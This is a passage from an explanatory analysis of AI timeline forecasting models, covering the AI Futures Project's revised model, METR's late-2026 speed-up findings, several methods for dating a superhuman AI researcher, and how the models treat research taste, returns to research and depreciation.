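Part of the first row reflects corrections to two errors. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research productivity made software improve twice as fast forever. The code also incorrectly interpolated AI's contribution between the present and full automation.

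In the revised model's three stages, AI automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Research taste means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The project prefers measuring taste to using Forethought's measure, which converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it still helps when compute for experiments is scarce.

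Whether improvements in taste alone can sustain acceleration depends on three quantities:

- how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones do
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

Each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last in the old model, but takes 1.2 times as long with the new central values. In terms of the power law, p for that contribution fell from about 1.5 to 0.74. The uncertainty is wide enough that doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations. Compute also keeps growing in this model, so AI can become superhuman fairly quickly even when taste alone would not sustain the acceleration.

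The shape of the time-horizon curve still had a large effect on the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, calculated that switching to a plain exponential would move the forecast date for automated coding five years later, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date was 2030. titotal's complaint about the old model also applies to the new one, though the project now reports the size of the effect.

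By August 2026 the project was looking for alternatives to time horizon as a basis for its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift, and preferred uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, they extrapolate the extra 0.5. This avoids translating task lengths into productivity, but it depends on knowing how much faster engineers really work.

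### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much larger change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now think AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

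They used several methods to date the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point of Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
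| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because most of them rely on evidence from Anthropic. An error in METR's estimate or in the staff reports would affect several of them at once.

The February date has another weakness, which is that it relies on the few simulations that matched an observation to which the model gave less than a 4% chance. Keeping only matching simulations is a reasonable way to update a model, but these few may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations for the model's error but did not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining simulations.

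A simple extrapolation of the speed-up depends heavily on two uncertain measurements. If the speed-up rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. At the same rate, the speed-up would be about 9.6 a year later. If the November figure were really 1.4, the part above 1 would only have doubled, and the speed-up a year later would be 2.6. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so an error of this size is quite possible.

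thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, makes the same general point about small changes in acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* instead disputes the measure of capability, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. On that view, time horizons exaggerate the starting level as well as the growth rate.

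More data could narrow the disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by its findings, said the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

### What each analysis varies and leaves out

The three groups of forecasters study different outcomes, so the parameter that matters most to one can be almost irrelevant to another.

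| Analysis | Outcome | Main inputs varied | Compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Whether growth accelerates | Growth of efficiency, research effort and time horizon | Fixed | None |
| Forethought | Progress within a year | Initial speed-up, returns to research, distance to the ceiling | Fixed | Varied |
| AI Futures Project | Dates of milestones | Requirements for automating coding, research taste, difficulty of new ideas | Grows | Included |

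Today's pace of progress has little effect on whether growth will eventually accelerate, but a large effect on forecasts for 2027. The initial speed-up in Forethought's simulation corresponds to k in the opening example. Doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast but doesn't change how far progress goes. The returns to research correspond to p. Their effect is modest at first and very large after many doublings.

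Depreciation is missing from the table because neither Tadepalli nor Forethought includes it, and the AI Futures Project's description of its model does not mention it. A variance-based analysis attributes none of the uncertainty to a parameter the model omits, however large its real effect, so depreciation appears unimportant in these forecasts partly by assumption.

For software, the assumption about how quickly know-how is lost makes little difference over a year. With Forethought's central values, software first doubles in about 11 days, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 22 per year. Losing 2% of know-how a year would cancel less than a thousandth of the gains.

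Depreciation matters more for chips, because keeping the stock of compute constant requires replacing chips that leave service. If nobody replaced them and the stock shrank by 30% a year, about the rate in the GATE model, Forethought's exponents imply that software research would be about 10% slower after one year than with a constant stock. This is small compared with the initial speed-up, which could be anything from a factor of 2 to a factor of 32. But after ten years without replacements, research would be about two-thirds slower.
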